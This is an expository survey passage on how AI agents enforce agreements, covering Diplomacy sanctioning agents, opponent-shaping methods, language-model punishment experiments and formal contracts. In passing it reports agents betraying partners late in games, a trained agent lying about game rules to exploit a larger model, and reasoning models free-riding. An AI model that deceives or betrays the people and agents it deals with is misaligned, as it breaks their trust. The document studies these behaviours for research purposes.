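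Human players sometimes follow the same strategy, keeping their promises for a long time before one crucial betrayal. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the game's design encourages this by rewarding players who break an agreement when the other side would find it hard to respond.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical example of the same weakness. In this variant of Diplomacy, players score points each year for owning more supply centers than military units, and play ends after a fixed number of years. Everyone does better by disarming, but a player that keeps or rebuilds its units can seize undefended centers.

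They analyze a toy version of Diplomacy with at least six players, in which everyone agrees to disband all their units in the winter of a particular year. If one player cheats, the others take its centers. They prove that, in a game lasting T years, this agreement is an equilibrium for every choice of year except T − 2. If the players disarm in that year, a cheater can take enough centers to profit before the others have time to retaliate. The others have enough time if disarmament happens earlier, and the cheater can't gain enough if it happens later.

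A known ending can have a similar effect on language models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a 2026 study of 25 models playing ten-round games, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of cases in round nine but never in round ten. Other models mostly kept cooperating even when nobody could punish them. Diplomacy has no fixed last turn, but a player who is close to winning can see that few turns remain.

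### What the designers supplied

Kramár and colleagues programmed the Sanctioning Agents to punish betrayal and set α to 1, so the agents did not discover for themselves that punishment deters it. This programming makes their threat much more reliable than one from an agent that reconsiders its interests every turn. In the example with Green and Red, Green attacks only because the program has changed its goal. It would have a better chance of winning if it did not attack, so its threat fails Selten's test of credibility.

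An agent trained only to earn as much as possible may never learn to punish broken agreements. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) describes pricing agents trained by reinforcement learning that had learned to be deterred from cutting prices. They kept their prices high but did not respond when a rival cut its price by 10%.

The fixed policy and value networks also limit how well the agents can punish. The agents simulate only one turn ahead, so a Sanctioning Agent can predict how an attack would change the next position but doesn't plan a campaign over several turns. The value network was never trained on games in which one player was set on punishing another, so its estimates may be wrong about both how much a punishment hurts its target and how much it sets back the punisher.

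Detection was also perfect, so a Defensive Agent never punished an innocent partner by mistake. Such mistakes are especially harmful when punishment lasts for the rest of the game. Suppose two honest agents make 50 contracts, and each contract has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged as broken. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Permanent punishment would end cooperation between many honest partners, so designers would have to allow for forgiveness or require stronger evidence before an agent retaliates. Either change would reduce the punishment that real deviators could expect.

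### Why a punisher has reason to stop

Kramár and colleagues also considered what might happen if the Sanctioning Agents could change their behavior through learning. They found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only near an equilibrium, so an agent can gain slightly if it alone changes its strategy.

A Sanctioning Agent could begin breaking agreements itself. Like the Learned Deviator, it could keep its contracts until late in the game, then betray its partners and win slightly more often than the others. If many agents learned to do this, there would be more breaches to punish, and punishing them would put the remaining sanctioning agents at a greater disadvantage.

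A Sanctioning Agent may also gain by keeping its own agreements but no longer punishing agents that break theirs. Green gave up 3 points to attack Red while the other players gained 13. If Red had also betrayed Blue, Green and Blue would each be better off building up their own position and leaving the attack to the other. The temptation is especially strong in a game that only one player can win, because the bystanders who benefit from a punishment are also the punisher's rivals.

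Agents could lose their readiness to punish even without such a temptation. As long as nobody breaks an agreement, a Sanctioning Agent and a Baseline Negotiator behave identically and win equally often, so learning gives an agent no reason to stay ready to punish. If enough agents lost that readiness, deviators could again win by breaking their contracts, and the remaining punishers might no longer have the majority they need. Bachrach and Kramár warn that these pressures could gradually erode cooperation.

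A punisher could save resources by giving up when punishment has no effect, but this would give a determined deviator a reason to hold out until the punishment stops. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), agents spend resources to punish defectors, and each agent becomes less likely to punish a particular opponent if earlier punishments have not reduced that opponent's defections. The Sanctioning Agents have no such rule and go on punishing until the end of the game.

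### More games and longer memories

Kramár and colleagues suggest that agents might cooperate more reliably if they played many games against the same opponents. A betrayal near the end of one game could then hurt the offender in the next. If the other six negotiators all refused to make agreements with an offender, its chance of winning each game might fall from 14.3% to about 6.3%, the earlier estimate for a silent agent among six negotiators.

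Suppose a late betrayal raises the offender's chance of winning the current game by 20 points. The keep-or-break condition, with one round now standing for a whole game, becomes

**20 ≤ 8 × d/(1 − d)**

so d must be at least about 0.71, which means that the agent expects at least two and a half more games on average. If the betrayal adds only 4 points, expecting half a further game is enough. Both calculations assume that all six opponents remember the betrayal and respond to it in the next game, although the Defensive Agents react only to breaches of their own contracts.

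Kramár and colleagues also propose, but do not test, systems for tracking trust and reputation, and court-like institutions that provide remedies for breach of contract.

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the sanctioning experiments. Later researchers have mostly used Diplomacy to study other questions. Mukobi and colleagues had language models play their welfare variant of the game and found that most achieved high welfare by disarming together but were highly exploitable. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) compares what language models promise in free conversation with their later moves, a comparison that requires another model to judge what they promised.

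## Whether agents learn or choose to punish on their own

The Sanctioning Agents in Diplomacy punish broken agreements because Kramár and colleagues programmed them to. Without such programming, an agent might still learn to retaliate through training, or a language model might choose to punish at a loss to itself when a game offers the option. Most of the games researchers have used to test this contain no spoken agreements, so players can act selfishly but cannot break a promise. The results are therefore evidence of how readily agents punish, but only indirect evidence of whether they keep their word.

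### Why independent learners end up defecting

A repeated prisoner's dilemma has equilibria in which both players cooperate, but agents that learn the game by trial and error usually end up defecting. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with agents simple enough to analyze exactly. Each agent remembers only the previous round, so its whole policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the round before. If both cooperate, each scores −1, and if both defect, each scores −2. A lone defector scores 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the partner's by 2, whatever the partner does.

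An independent learner, which Foerster and colleagues call naive, changes its probabilities in whatever direction would raise its own score if the partner's policy stayed the same. Suppose the partner reacts only to the learner's last move, and is more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection by a margin s. Cooperating then costs the learner 1 now and brings in 2 × s on average in the next round, so it pays only if

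**1 ≤ 2 × d × s**

where d is again the weight on the next round. Foerster and colleagues set d to 0.96, so s has to be at least 0.52. The partner must already be strongly reciprocal, and agents that start with random probabilities rarely are, so both usually learn to defect. An agent that defects after every outcome no longer reacts to anything. That brings s down to zero and leaves its partner with no reason to try cooperating again.

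Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost the same as permanent mutual defection.

### Learning that shapes the partner

A naive learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment, although the partner is learning too. In opponent shaping, an agent accounts for how its behavior will change what its partner learns, and acts to steer that learning.

Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in a method they call LOLA, after the initials of their title. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected total scores, and suppose that a single number describes each policy, θ₁ for the first agent and θ₂ for its partner. LOLA then changes θ₁ by

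**δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)**

where δ and η are the sizes of the two agents' learning steps. The first term is the ordinary one, which a naive learner also uses. In the second term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is what the first agent gains if its partner's policy changes, and the last factor is how much the first agent can influence the direction of that change.

Suppose θ₁ is how strongly the first agent's cooperation depends on what its partner just did, and θ₂ is how often the partner cooperates. The first agent gains when the partner cooperates more, so ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is positive. The partner gains more from cooperating when the first agent reciprocates more strongly, so the last factor is positive too. LOLA therefore pushes the first agent towards rewarding cooperation and punishing defection, even when this lowers its payoff in the short run.

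Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 that permanent cooperation would bring. Most of them learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. Foerster and colleagues put the rate of tit-for-tat at 81.0% for LOLA and 20.8% for naive learners. The scores are a safer guide than these rates, because the figure for naive learners is hard to interpret. If a fifth of the naive pairs had really settled into mutual tit-for-tat, naive pairs would have averaged about −1.8 overall.

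An agent that cared only about its own score would also choose LOLA over naive learning. Against a naive partner, LOLA scored −1.28, compared with −1.99 for a naive learner. Against a LOLA partner, it scored −1.04, compared with −1.54 for a naive learner.

These results depend on the agent knowing a lot about its partner. The basic version of LOLA reads the partner's policy directly. Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in a grid game where picking up a coin of the other player's color earns a point but makes that player lose two. LOLA agents took coins of their own color about 80% of the time, but only about 60% when they had to estimate the partner's policy from its moves. LOLA also treats the partner as a naive learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, each models the other incorrectly. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape its partner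 without having to adapt in turn.

### A simpler rule with the same effect

LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters in the policy, which rules it out for language models. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes a cheaper method. An action's advantage is how much better an agent expects to do by taking that action than by following its usual policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment instead scores each action by

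**A₁ + βγ × A₂ × (A₁ summed over earlier rounds)**

where A₁ is the agent's own advantage, A₂ is its partner's, β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ is a discount that also gives older rounds less weight in the sum.

Suppose β and γ are both 1, and an action hurts the agent by 1 but helps its partner by 2. If the agent's advantages so far add up to +3, the action scores −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, and training reinforces it. If they add up to −3, the same action scores −1 + 2 × (−3) = −7, and training discourages it. With that same total of −3, an action that hurts the partner by 2 and doesn't affect the agent scores +6. The agent thus learns to help a partner when their dealings have gone well and to hurt it when they have gone badly.

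The designers don't tell the agent when or how to punish, but they chose a training rule that rewards hurting the partner after a bad run. Agents therefore don't learn to retaliate from self-interest and experience alone. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* shows that LOLA's update has the same basic form as this rule, which suggests that the same mechanism produces reciprocity under both.

### Training language models to reciprocate

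Reinforcement learning can erode the cooperation that might otherwise make enforcement unnecessary for language models, which are trained on a great deal of writing about fairness and often cooperate without special training. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) trained models from several families in three two-player games, with each agent maximizing its own reward. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated some of the time at first, then drifted towards defection. In all three games, they ended up playing greedily.

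One of the games, Trust-and-Split, comes close to negotiation. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They exchange messages, then each claims a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Players can lie about their hands, but both hands become public before the next round, so the partner can always find out.

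The best joint policy is to report hands truthfully and let the winning hand take everything, which gives each player an average of 50 points a round. If both always claim all ten coins, each averages 27.5. A player with the losing hand who claims everything gets five coins, worth 5 points to it, and its partner loses 50. If the partner then turns greedy for good, the offender loses 22.5 points in every later round. The keep-or-break condition becomes 5 ≤ 22.5 × d/(1 − d), which holds for any d above about 0.18. Honest dealing is the better choice here by a wide margin, but ordinary training still produced greedy agents, which reported their hands truthfully and then each claimed all the coins.

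Piche and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with Advantage Alignment, in eight separate runs. They compared it with two other versions of the same model: a greedy one trained for its own reward, and a generous one trained to maximize the two players' combined reward. Average points per round in Trust-and-Split were:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
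| Generous with generous | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Generous with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with generous | 44.9 | 37.1 |

A greedy agent earns 50.6 with a generous partner but only 30.0 with one trained with Advantage Alignment. An Advantage Alignment agent earns 41.6 when paired with another, so greed earns less than cooperation when the partner retaliates. In one sample game, an Advantage Alignment agent claimed coins it had little use for after its partner had done the same. It went back to cooperating two rounds later, once its partner had.

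A harder test is to let a new agent practice against a fixed opponent and look for the opponent's weaknesses. The new agent learned to cooperate with an Advantage Alignment agent, but it learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running at low reasoning effort. It sometimes lied about the rules, claiming for instance that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and the larger model accepted this. Prompting models to play tit-for-tat, instead of training them, worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two richer games.

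The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split still ended with greedy agents, so the other six must have averaged about 46 points. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on a model from another family, Olmo 3 7B, training broke down in all three runs. If β is too large, agents can raise their score by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Training also requires access to both agents' rewards. A company that trains its own negotiator can simulate the other side, but it won't know what a real competitor's agent is trying to maximize.

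The evidence for more than two players comes from agents that aren't language models. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) used Advantage Alignment in a simulation of companies' climate investments and found that the method reached the same good outcome with up to ten agents. Agents trained to maximize everyone's combined reward failed to find the best outcome when there were more than two of them.

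Opponent shaping makes retaliation useful to an agent but does not make the agent fair. The Advantage Alignment agents took somewhat more than their share from generous partners, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tests shaping both to exploit a partner and to bring about cooperation.

### Punishing on behalf of others

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can retaliate without giving up any reward in that round. The harder case is an agent that gives up some of its own reward to punish someone who harmed others. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) point out in *Normative Modules* that such an agent gets no direct benefit, so it needs another incentive. They write that in reinforcement learning experiments, this incentive is either a private gain, such as getting rid of a competitor, or a reward that the environment gives for particular sanctions.

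In the earlier example of ten traders, a trader spent 1 to punish a cheat and got back only 0.5, its share of the benefit. If the designer pays a bonus of 0.6 for each justified punishment, the trader gains 0.1 overall and has a reason to punish. The bonus solves second-order free riding only as long as someone pays it, and whoever pays must also decide which punishments are justified.

Sarkar and colleagues summarize an experiment of this kind by Vinitsky and colleagues (2023), in which agents learn norms from public sanctions. Each agent sees which actions the others approve and disapprove of, and learns from this to predict how the group will judge an action. A bandwagon effect then stabilizes the norm, because agents sanction what they have seen others sanction. The method works only if sanctions are public, and outside a simulation agents may see few of them.

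Sarkar and colleagues group this experiment with work by Köster and colleagues (2022), and describe the approach as training agents with norms and rewards for punishment that the designers set. Such experiments can show that agents learn whom to punish and that the threat of punishment changes how others behave. They can't show that agents would keep punishing at a net loss, because the reward offsets what they lose by punishing.

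Even if agents are rewarded for punishing, they still have to agree on which actions deserve punishment. Sarkar and colleagues propose that an authority settle this through public rulings, as in Hadfield and Weingast's model. As long as the others follow the rulings, no agent gains by applying its own standard.

They tested part of this idea in a fruit-harvesting game. A language-model agent joined a group whose other members followed fixed programs, and it had to work out which of several authorities the group obeyed. Agents with a component built for this task identified the right authority faster than agents without it, and were better at ignoring an authority that nobody followed. However, the agents were only learning to comply with a punishment system, and the designers had programmed the group that maintained it.

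### Language models that can pay to punish

Language models offer a more direct test, because an experimenter can describe the option to punish and see who pays for it. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, did this with a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between two institutions, one with sanctions and one without. The game multiplied each institution's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. Members of the sanctioning institution could then spend up to 20 further tokens, each of which either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away.

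If all seven agents join the same institution, each gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of every token it contributes. An agent therefore saves about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing instead of all 20. Six punishment tokens would take away 18 and make free riding a loss, so each of the other six agents needs to spend only one. A single agent could also spend all six itself. If the free rider then contributed 20 tokens in every round, the punisher would gain about 4.6 tokens per round and recover its six tokens in two rounds. But it would gain more if another agent did the punishing. Agents also received new labels in every round, so nobody could track a particular offender.

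Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They counted an agent as a free rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctioning institution | Free riders | Punishment tokens per reward token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
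| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

The first four models, all non-reasoning, contributed more than any of the reasoning models. In the human experiment the game is based on, participants contributed 18.3 tokens on average and used 1.66 punishments for every reward.

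The reasoning models differ too much to support a rule that reasoning produces free riders. At medium effort, o3-mini never free-rode and always chose the sanctioning institution, though it contributed only around half its tokens. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

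The payoffs give a better estimate of how much the models punished than the ratios do, because a model that gives many rewards will have a low ratio even if it punishes regularly. If nobody punishes, an agent should average 40 tokens per round plus 0.6 for each token contributed, since rewards only move tokens from one agent to another. Each punishment token destroys 4 tokens, the one spent and the 3 taken away. Without punishment, GPT-4o should have averaged 48.2, and it actually averaged 48.1, so it punished almost nobody. Llama should have averaged 51.2 but averaged 46.8, which implies about one punishment token per agent per round. Actual punishment therefore does not explain GPT-4o's cooperation, though the possibility of punishment may have helped.

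Punishment can also make agents lose more than they gain. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini agents earned an average of 37.0 tokens, less than the 40 they would have received if nobody had contributed or punished.

o1-mini avoided the sanctioning institution in most rounds, and it sometimes justified contributing nothing by saying that the other institution could not enforce cooperation. An agent that plans to free-ride has good reason to join a group that cannot punish it, so sanctions that agents can opt out of may miss the agents they are meant to deter.

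### When punishment hits the wrong players

A willingness to punish helps only if the punishment falls on offenders and they respond to it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested both conditions in a public goods game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Groups of four played ten rounds. Each token put in the pot returned 0.4 to every player, so the contributor lost 0.6. In one version, players could then anonymously spend 1 token to take 3 from another player.

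Among people, the option to punish raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Among the models, it lowered them slightly at every size:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final-round contribution without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment received per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
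| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

Three of the models punished generous players more than selfish ones. If the last column counts punishment points, each worth 3 tokens, then in a group of 1.5-billion-parameter models, contributing one more token cost a player about 1.9 tokens in extra punishment, on top of the 0.6 it already cost. Some people also punish cooperators, often in revenge for having been punished, but revenge doesn't explain the models' behavior, because the punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment it handed out in the next.

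The largest model punished players more when they contributed less. On the same reading, each extra token contributed spared a player about 0.75 tokens of punishment, more than the 0.6 tokens the player lost by contributing it. That should have made contributing profitable, but contributions didn't rise.

Teo's other results suggest a reason. Human contributions usually decline over ten rounds as people adjust to one another, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. Teo concludes that the models choose a level of play that fits the general type of game and then stick to it. Punishment during a game cannot deter an agent that doesn't adjust to what happens in it, even if its partners punish the right players.

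These results need replication. The study is a single-author working draft on one model family, and Teo warns that whom the models punished changed considerably with model size and with the wording of the instructions. The program that read the models' answers also recorded a zero whenever it couldn't find a number, so the models may have punished more than it recorded.

### Punishing those who do not punish

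One classic answer to second-order free riding is to punish players who fail to punish. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, simulated it with eight language-model agents who repeatedly eat out in groups of four and split the bill. Ordering the expensive meal counts as defecting. Each agent's prompt assigned it one of four strategies:

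- An Easy Going Cooperator orders the cheap meal and never punishes.
- A Cooperator-Punisher orders the cheap meal and punishes defectors.
- A Moralist does the same, and also punishes anyone who lets a defector or another non-punisher off.
- A Reluctant Cooperator defects until somebody punishes it, then cooperates from then on.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point when it punishes and its target loses 3. An Easy Going Cooperator saves 1 point by letting a defector off, but loses 3 if a Moralist notices and punishes it. With even one watchful Moralist in the group, the Cooperator loses less by punishing defectors than by leaving that to others.

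After each meal, every agent compared its total score with that of a randomly chosen agent and might copy that agent's strategy. A formula decided whether it did:

**probability of copying = 1/(1 + e^(own score − other's score))**

An agent that is 2 points behind has about an 88% chance of copying the other agent, compared with 50% when their scores are equal.

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran six simulations of ten meals each. In the two that did not specify the cost of punishment, Reluctant Cooperators took over. In the four where punishment cost the target 3 or 6 times as much as the punisher, Moralists and Cooperator-Punishers displaced the Reluctant Cooperators.

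The models did not choose to punish in these runs. They followed the strategies in their prompts, choosing meals without error, and the formula determined which strategies spread. The simulations show that punishment can spread among agents that copy success, provided that some of them start out as punishers and that punishment hurts its target enough. With one run per setting, they can't show how often this would happen. The strategies come from a model by Boyd and Richerson, who described punishment in the title of their 1992 paper as allowing the evolution of cooperation "or anything else", so moralists could enforce a rule against contributing just as effectively.

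Readiness to punish can fade here, as it could among the Sanctioning Agents. Once everyone cooperates, all the cooperative strategies earn the same, and the copying formula moves agents between them at random. In two of the simulations, the population was still drifting between Moralists and Cooperator-Punishers at the end, and the Easy Going Cooperator's strategy could spread in the same way.

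## Contracts with automatic fines

Punishment by other agents depends on some agent being willing to give up some of its own reward to punish. The designer of a simulation can avoid this problem by having the environment collect the penalty. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) describes such a mechanism for reinforcement learning agents. Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract, meaning a rule that moves reward between agents depending on the state of the game and what each agent does. If any other agent vetoes it, they all play the original game. Otherwise, the transfers run automatically.

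Let Rᵢ(s, a) be agent *i*'s ordinary reward when the game is in state s and the agents take the actions a. Under a contract θ, the agent instead receives

**Rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a)**

where the θᵢ of all the agents add up to zero. One agent's fine is therefore another's income, unlike the punishment tokens in the public goods games, which destroyed reward on both sides.

### A fine of 1.5 for defecting

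Christoffersen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a prisoner's dilemma in which a defector pays a fine of 1.5. With the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used, the contract has the following effect (Red's payoff first):

| Actions | Before signing | Transfer | After signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | None | −1, −1 |
| Red cooperates, Green defects | −3, 0 | Green pays Red 1.5 | −1.5, −1.5 |
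| Red defects, Green cooperates | 0, −3 | Red pays Green 1.5 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | The two fines cancel out | −2, −2 |

Before signing, Red gains 1 by defecting, whatever Green does. It gets 0 instead of −1 if Green cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if Green defects. After signing, defecting leaves Red 0.5 worse off, with −1.5 instead of −1 if Green cooperates, and −2 instead of −1.5 if Green defects. Green faces the same choice, so both cooperate without having to trust each other to do so.

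Both agents also have a reason to sign, because a veto leads to mutual defection and a payoff of −2 each, while the contract leads to −1 each. Any fine above 1 would work, because detection is certain and a defector gains only 1. Like any one-off fine, it works even without future rounds.

### Why every equilibrium is efficient

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a much more general result. When agents can sign such contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game maximizes the agents' total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if it passes Selten's test, so that no player relies on a threat it would not carry out. The theorem covers Markov games, in which the current state and the agents' actions determine the rewards and the odds of each next state. It depends on several conditions:

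- The space of possible contracts is rich enough. It has to include fines large enough to deter every departure from the best joint plan, and side payments large enough to win everyone's consent.
- The game is fully observable. For the fines to work, the contract must at least be able to identify the agent that departed from the plan, a property that Christoffersen and colleagues call detectable deviators.
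- A single agent proposes, and each of the others can only accept or veto.
- The transfers are binding once everyone has accepted.

The proof resembles the reasoning in an ultimatum. Suppose that W is the highest total reward the group could achieve, and that the other agents would earn V between them if somebody vetoed the contract. The proposer can then do the following:

1. It finds the joint plan that produces W.
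2. It sets a fine for departing from the plan that exceeds anything an agent could gain by doing so.
3. It adds side payments that leave each of the other agents very slightly better off than after a veto, so none of them vetoes.
4. It keeps the rest, which is almost W − V.

No contract could give the proposer more than W − V, because the total can't exceed W and the other agents would veto anything worse than no deal. If an equilibrium produced a total below W, the proposer would get less than W − V and could gain by proposing the contract above, so no such equilibrium exists.

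This result is stronger than the folk theorem, which does not rule out mutual defection. It is stronger because the proposer itself gains from removing any waste.

The theorem does not guarantee a fair outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the highest possible total reward, W, is −2, and Green would get −2 after a veto, so Red can keep almost 0. Red proposes the fine of 1.5 together with a fixed payment of almost 1 from Green. Both then cooperate, which maximizes total reward, but Red gets almost all the improvement. Red ends up with about 0 and Green with about −2, which is hardly better than Green would do without a contract.

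The result also depends on who may propose. If a contract required two agents to submit identical proposals at the same time, it would be an equilibrium for both to propose no contract, because neither could create one by changing only its own proposal.

The enforcer needs to know who defected because the transfers have to add up to zero. If it can see only that somebody defected, it can't fine both players, since whatever one loses the other must receive. If it always transfers reward from Red to Green, Green has more reason to defect than before. An enforcer that could destroy reward, or send it to an outsider, could fine both players.

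*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to games in which agents see only part of what happens. It shows that a richer space of contracts still raises total reward. This is weaker than the original theorem, because the higher total may still fall short of the maximum.

### Training agents to sign

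The theorem applies to agents that already know how every contract would turn out. Agents that learn by trial and error have to discover this, and can easily get it wrong. An untrained agent acts almost at random, so it runs up fines under any contract it signs. It may learn not to sign and never discover what the contract would be worth once it knew how to act under it.

Christoffersen and colleagues address this with a training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), which trains the two skills separately. In the first stage, the agents play under randomly drawn contracts that they cannot refuse. Each agent's policy receives the contract's terms as an input, so it learns how to act under many different contracts. The method is called "multi-objective" because each contract changes the rewards and so gives the agent a different objective. In the second stage,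 the agents keep these policies and learn which contracts to propose and accept.

The test games include two in which agents move only once, the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, and three that unfold over time. In Harvest, agents pick apples that grow back only if enough are left nearby. In Emergency Merge, cars have to make way for an ambulance. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent removes waste from a river, and agents can't pick apples while cleaning. The groups had up to eight agents.

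The researchers designed a type of contract by hand for each domain. The contract in Cleanup rewards an agent for removing waste, rather than fining it for not doing so, and charges the other agents for the reward. Suppose there are four agents, and removing one piece of waste costs the cleaner 1 in lost apples but brings each agent 0.5. Cleaning raises the group's total by 1, but the cleaner loses 0.5, so nobody cleans. If the other three each pay the cleaner 0.2, the cleaner gains 0.1 and each of the others gains 0.3. Any total payment between 0.5 and 1.5 leaves everyone better off.

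*Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, Christoffersen's 2024 thesis on the same framework, concludes that contracts lead to higher total reward in practice as well as in theory. It leaves scaling to larger groups for future work.

These results show that selfish learners can find and use a good contract when a person has already worked out which behavior it should reward. They are weaker evidence that agents could write such contracts themselves. Haupt and colleagues describe the choice of contract space as a trade-off, since a richer space contains better contracts but leaves the agents more to explore. The theorem requires a rich space, where training is harder.

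### Contracts that restrict what agents can do

An agent that faces a fine can still defect and pay it. A contract can instead remove the forbidden action. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) tests both approaches in a game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each. On its turn, a player gives one of its own chips to another player or discards it. The player with the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, which is shared if players tie.

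If everyone discards, all three tie and get 1/3 each. If two players exchange chips, they beat the third and get 1/2 each, but each would do better still by receiving chips and giving none. Ordinary reinforcement learning led all three to discard. When a program that copied the learner's gifts replaced one player, the learner began to give, so the agents could respond to reciprocity but did not develop it on their own.

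Hughes and colleagues then let the agents make contracts. At each step, an agent can name a partner, an action it wants from that partner and an action it promises in return. If two agents submit matching offers, the environment sets the probability of each agent's other actions to zero (action masking). Two agents that could sign contracts consistently reached a two-way draw against one that could not. When all three could sign, they competed for partners, and their rewards fluctuated as alliances changed.

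Hughes and colleagues comment that binding agreements covering every eventuality "trivialize trust", and they call masking a heavy-handed way to enforce a contract. They also tested a version closer to contract law, in which an agent had six time steps to do what it had promised and received a penalty of −1 if it did not. The victim got nothing, whereas in a formal contract the fine is transferred to the victim.

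A whole game of Gifting is worth at most 1, so an agent could never gain more from breaking a contract than it lost to the penalty. But agents still had to learn this. An agent can avoid the penalty either by keeping its contracts or by never signing any, and early in training the second is easier to learn. MOCA is meant to solve this problem. The researchers therefore forced agents to make particular offers with a probability of at least 0.5 during training. The agents first signed contracts to discard together, and only later discovered contracts to exchange gifts.

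The agents learned to form alliances under the penalty, but gave fewer gifts than under masking. Hughes and colleagues think this is probably because the agents did not always keep their contracts, so some fear of betrayal remained. Even when a penalty makes honesty more profitable, then, agents may still break some contracts if they have not fully learned how the penalty works.

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) presents RICE-N, a simulation that combines a model of the climate with a model of the economy and treats each region of the world as an agent. At each step, which might represent five years, the regions negotiate and then set their savings, trade, tariffs and efforts to cut emissions. The simulation represents international agreements with masks, which remove some of a region's choices. If a region agrees to a mitigation rate of at least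 20%, for example, the mask removes all lower rates. Regions can reject an agreement before it binds them.

No world authority could impose such a mask on a real country, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that fully binding agreements are less realistic. They suggest showing each region whether the others complied, so that regions can learn to punish breaches or keep reputation scores. A simulation with masks, much like the BANDANA league in Diplomacy, can show which agreements are worth having, but not whether the parties would keep them.

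### Commitments that agents learn to make

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, also bind actions, but train agents to decide what to propose and when to commit. They call their setting a Markov Commitment Game. Each step has three stages:

1. Every agent announces an action it proposes to take.
2. Every agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
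3. If all of them commit, the environment carries out the proposed actions. If even one refuses, each agent acts as it likes.

An agent that commits to cooperating therefore can't end up cooperating alone. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, and the best one for both players. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, because an agent that expects the other not to commit gains nothing by committing. Formal contracts give a stronger guarantee, since every equilibrium under them maximizes total reward.

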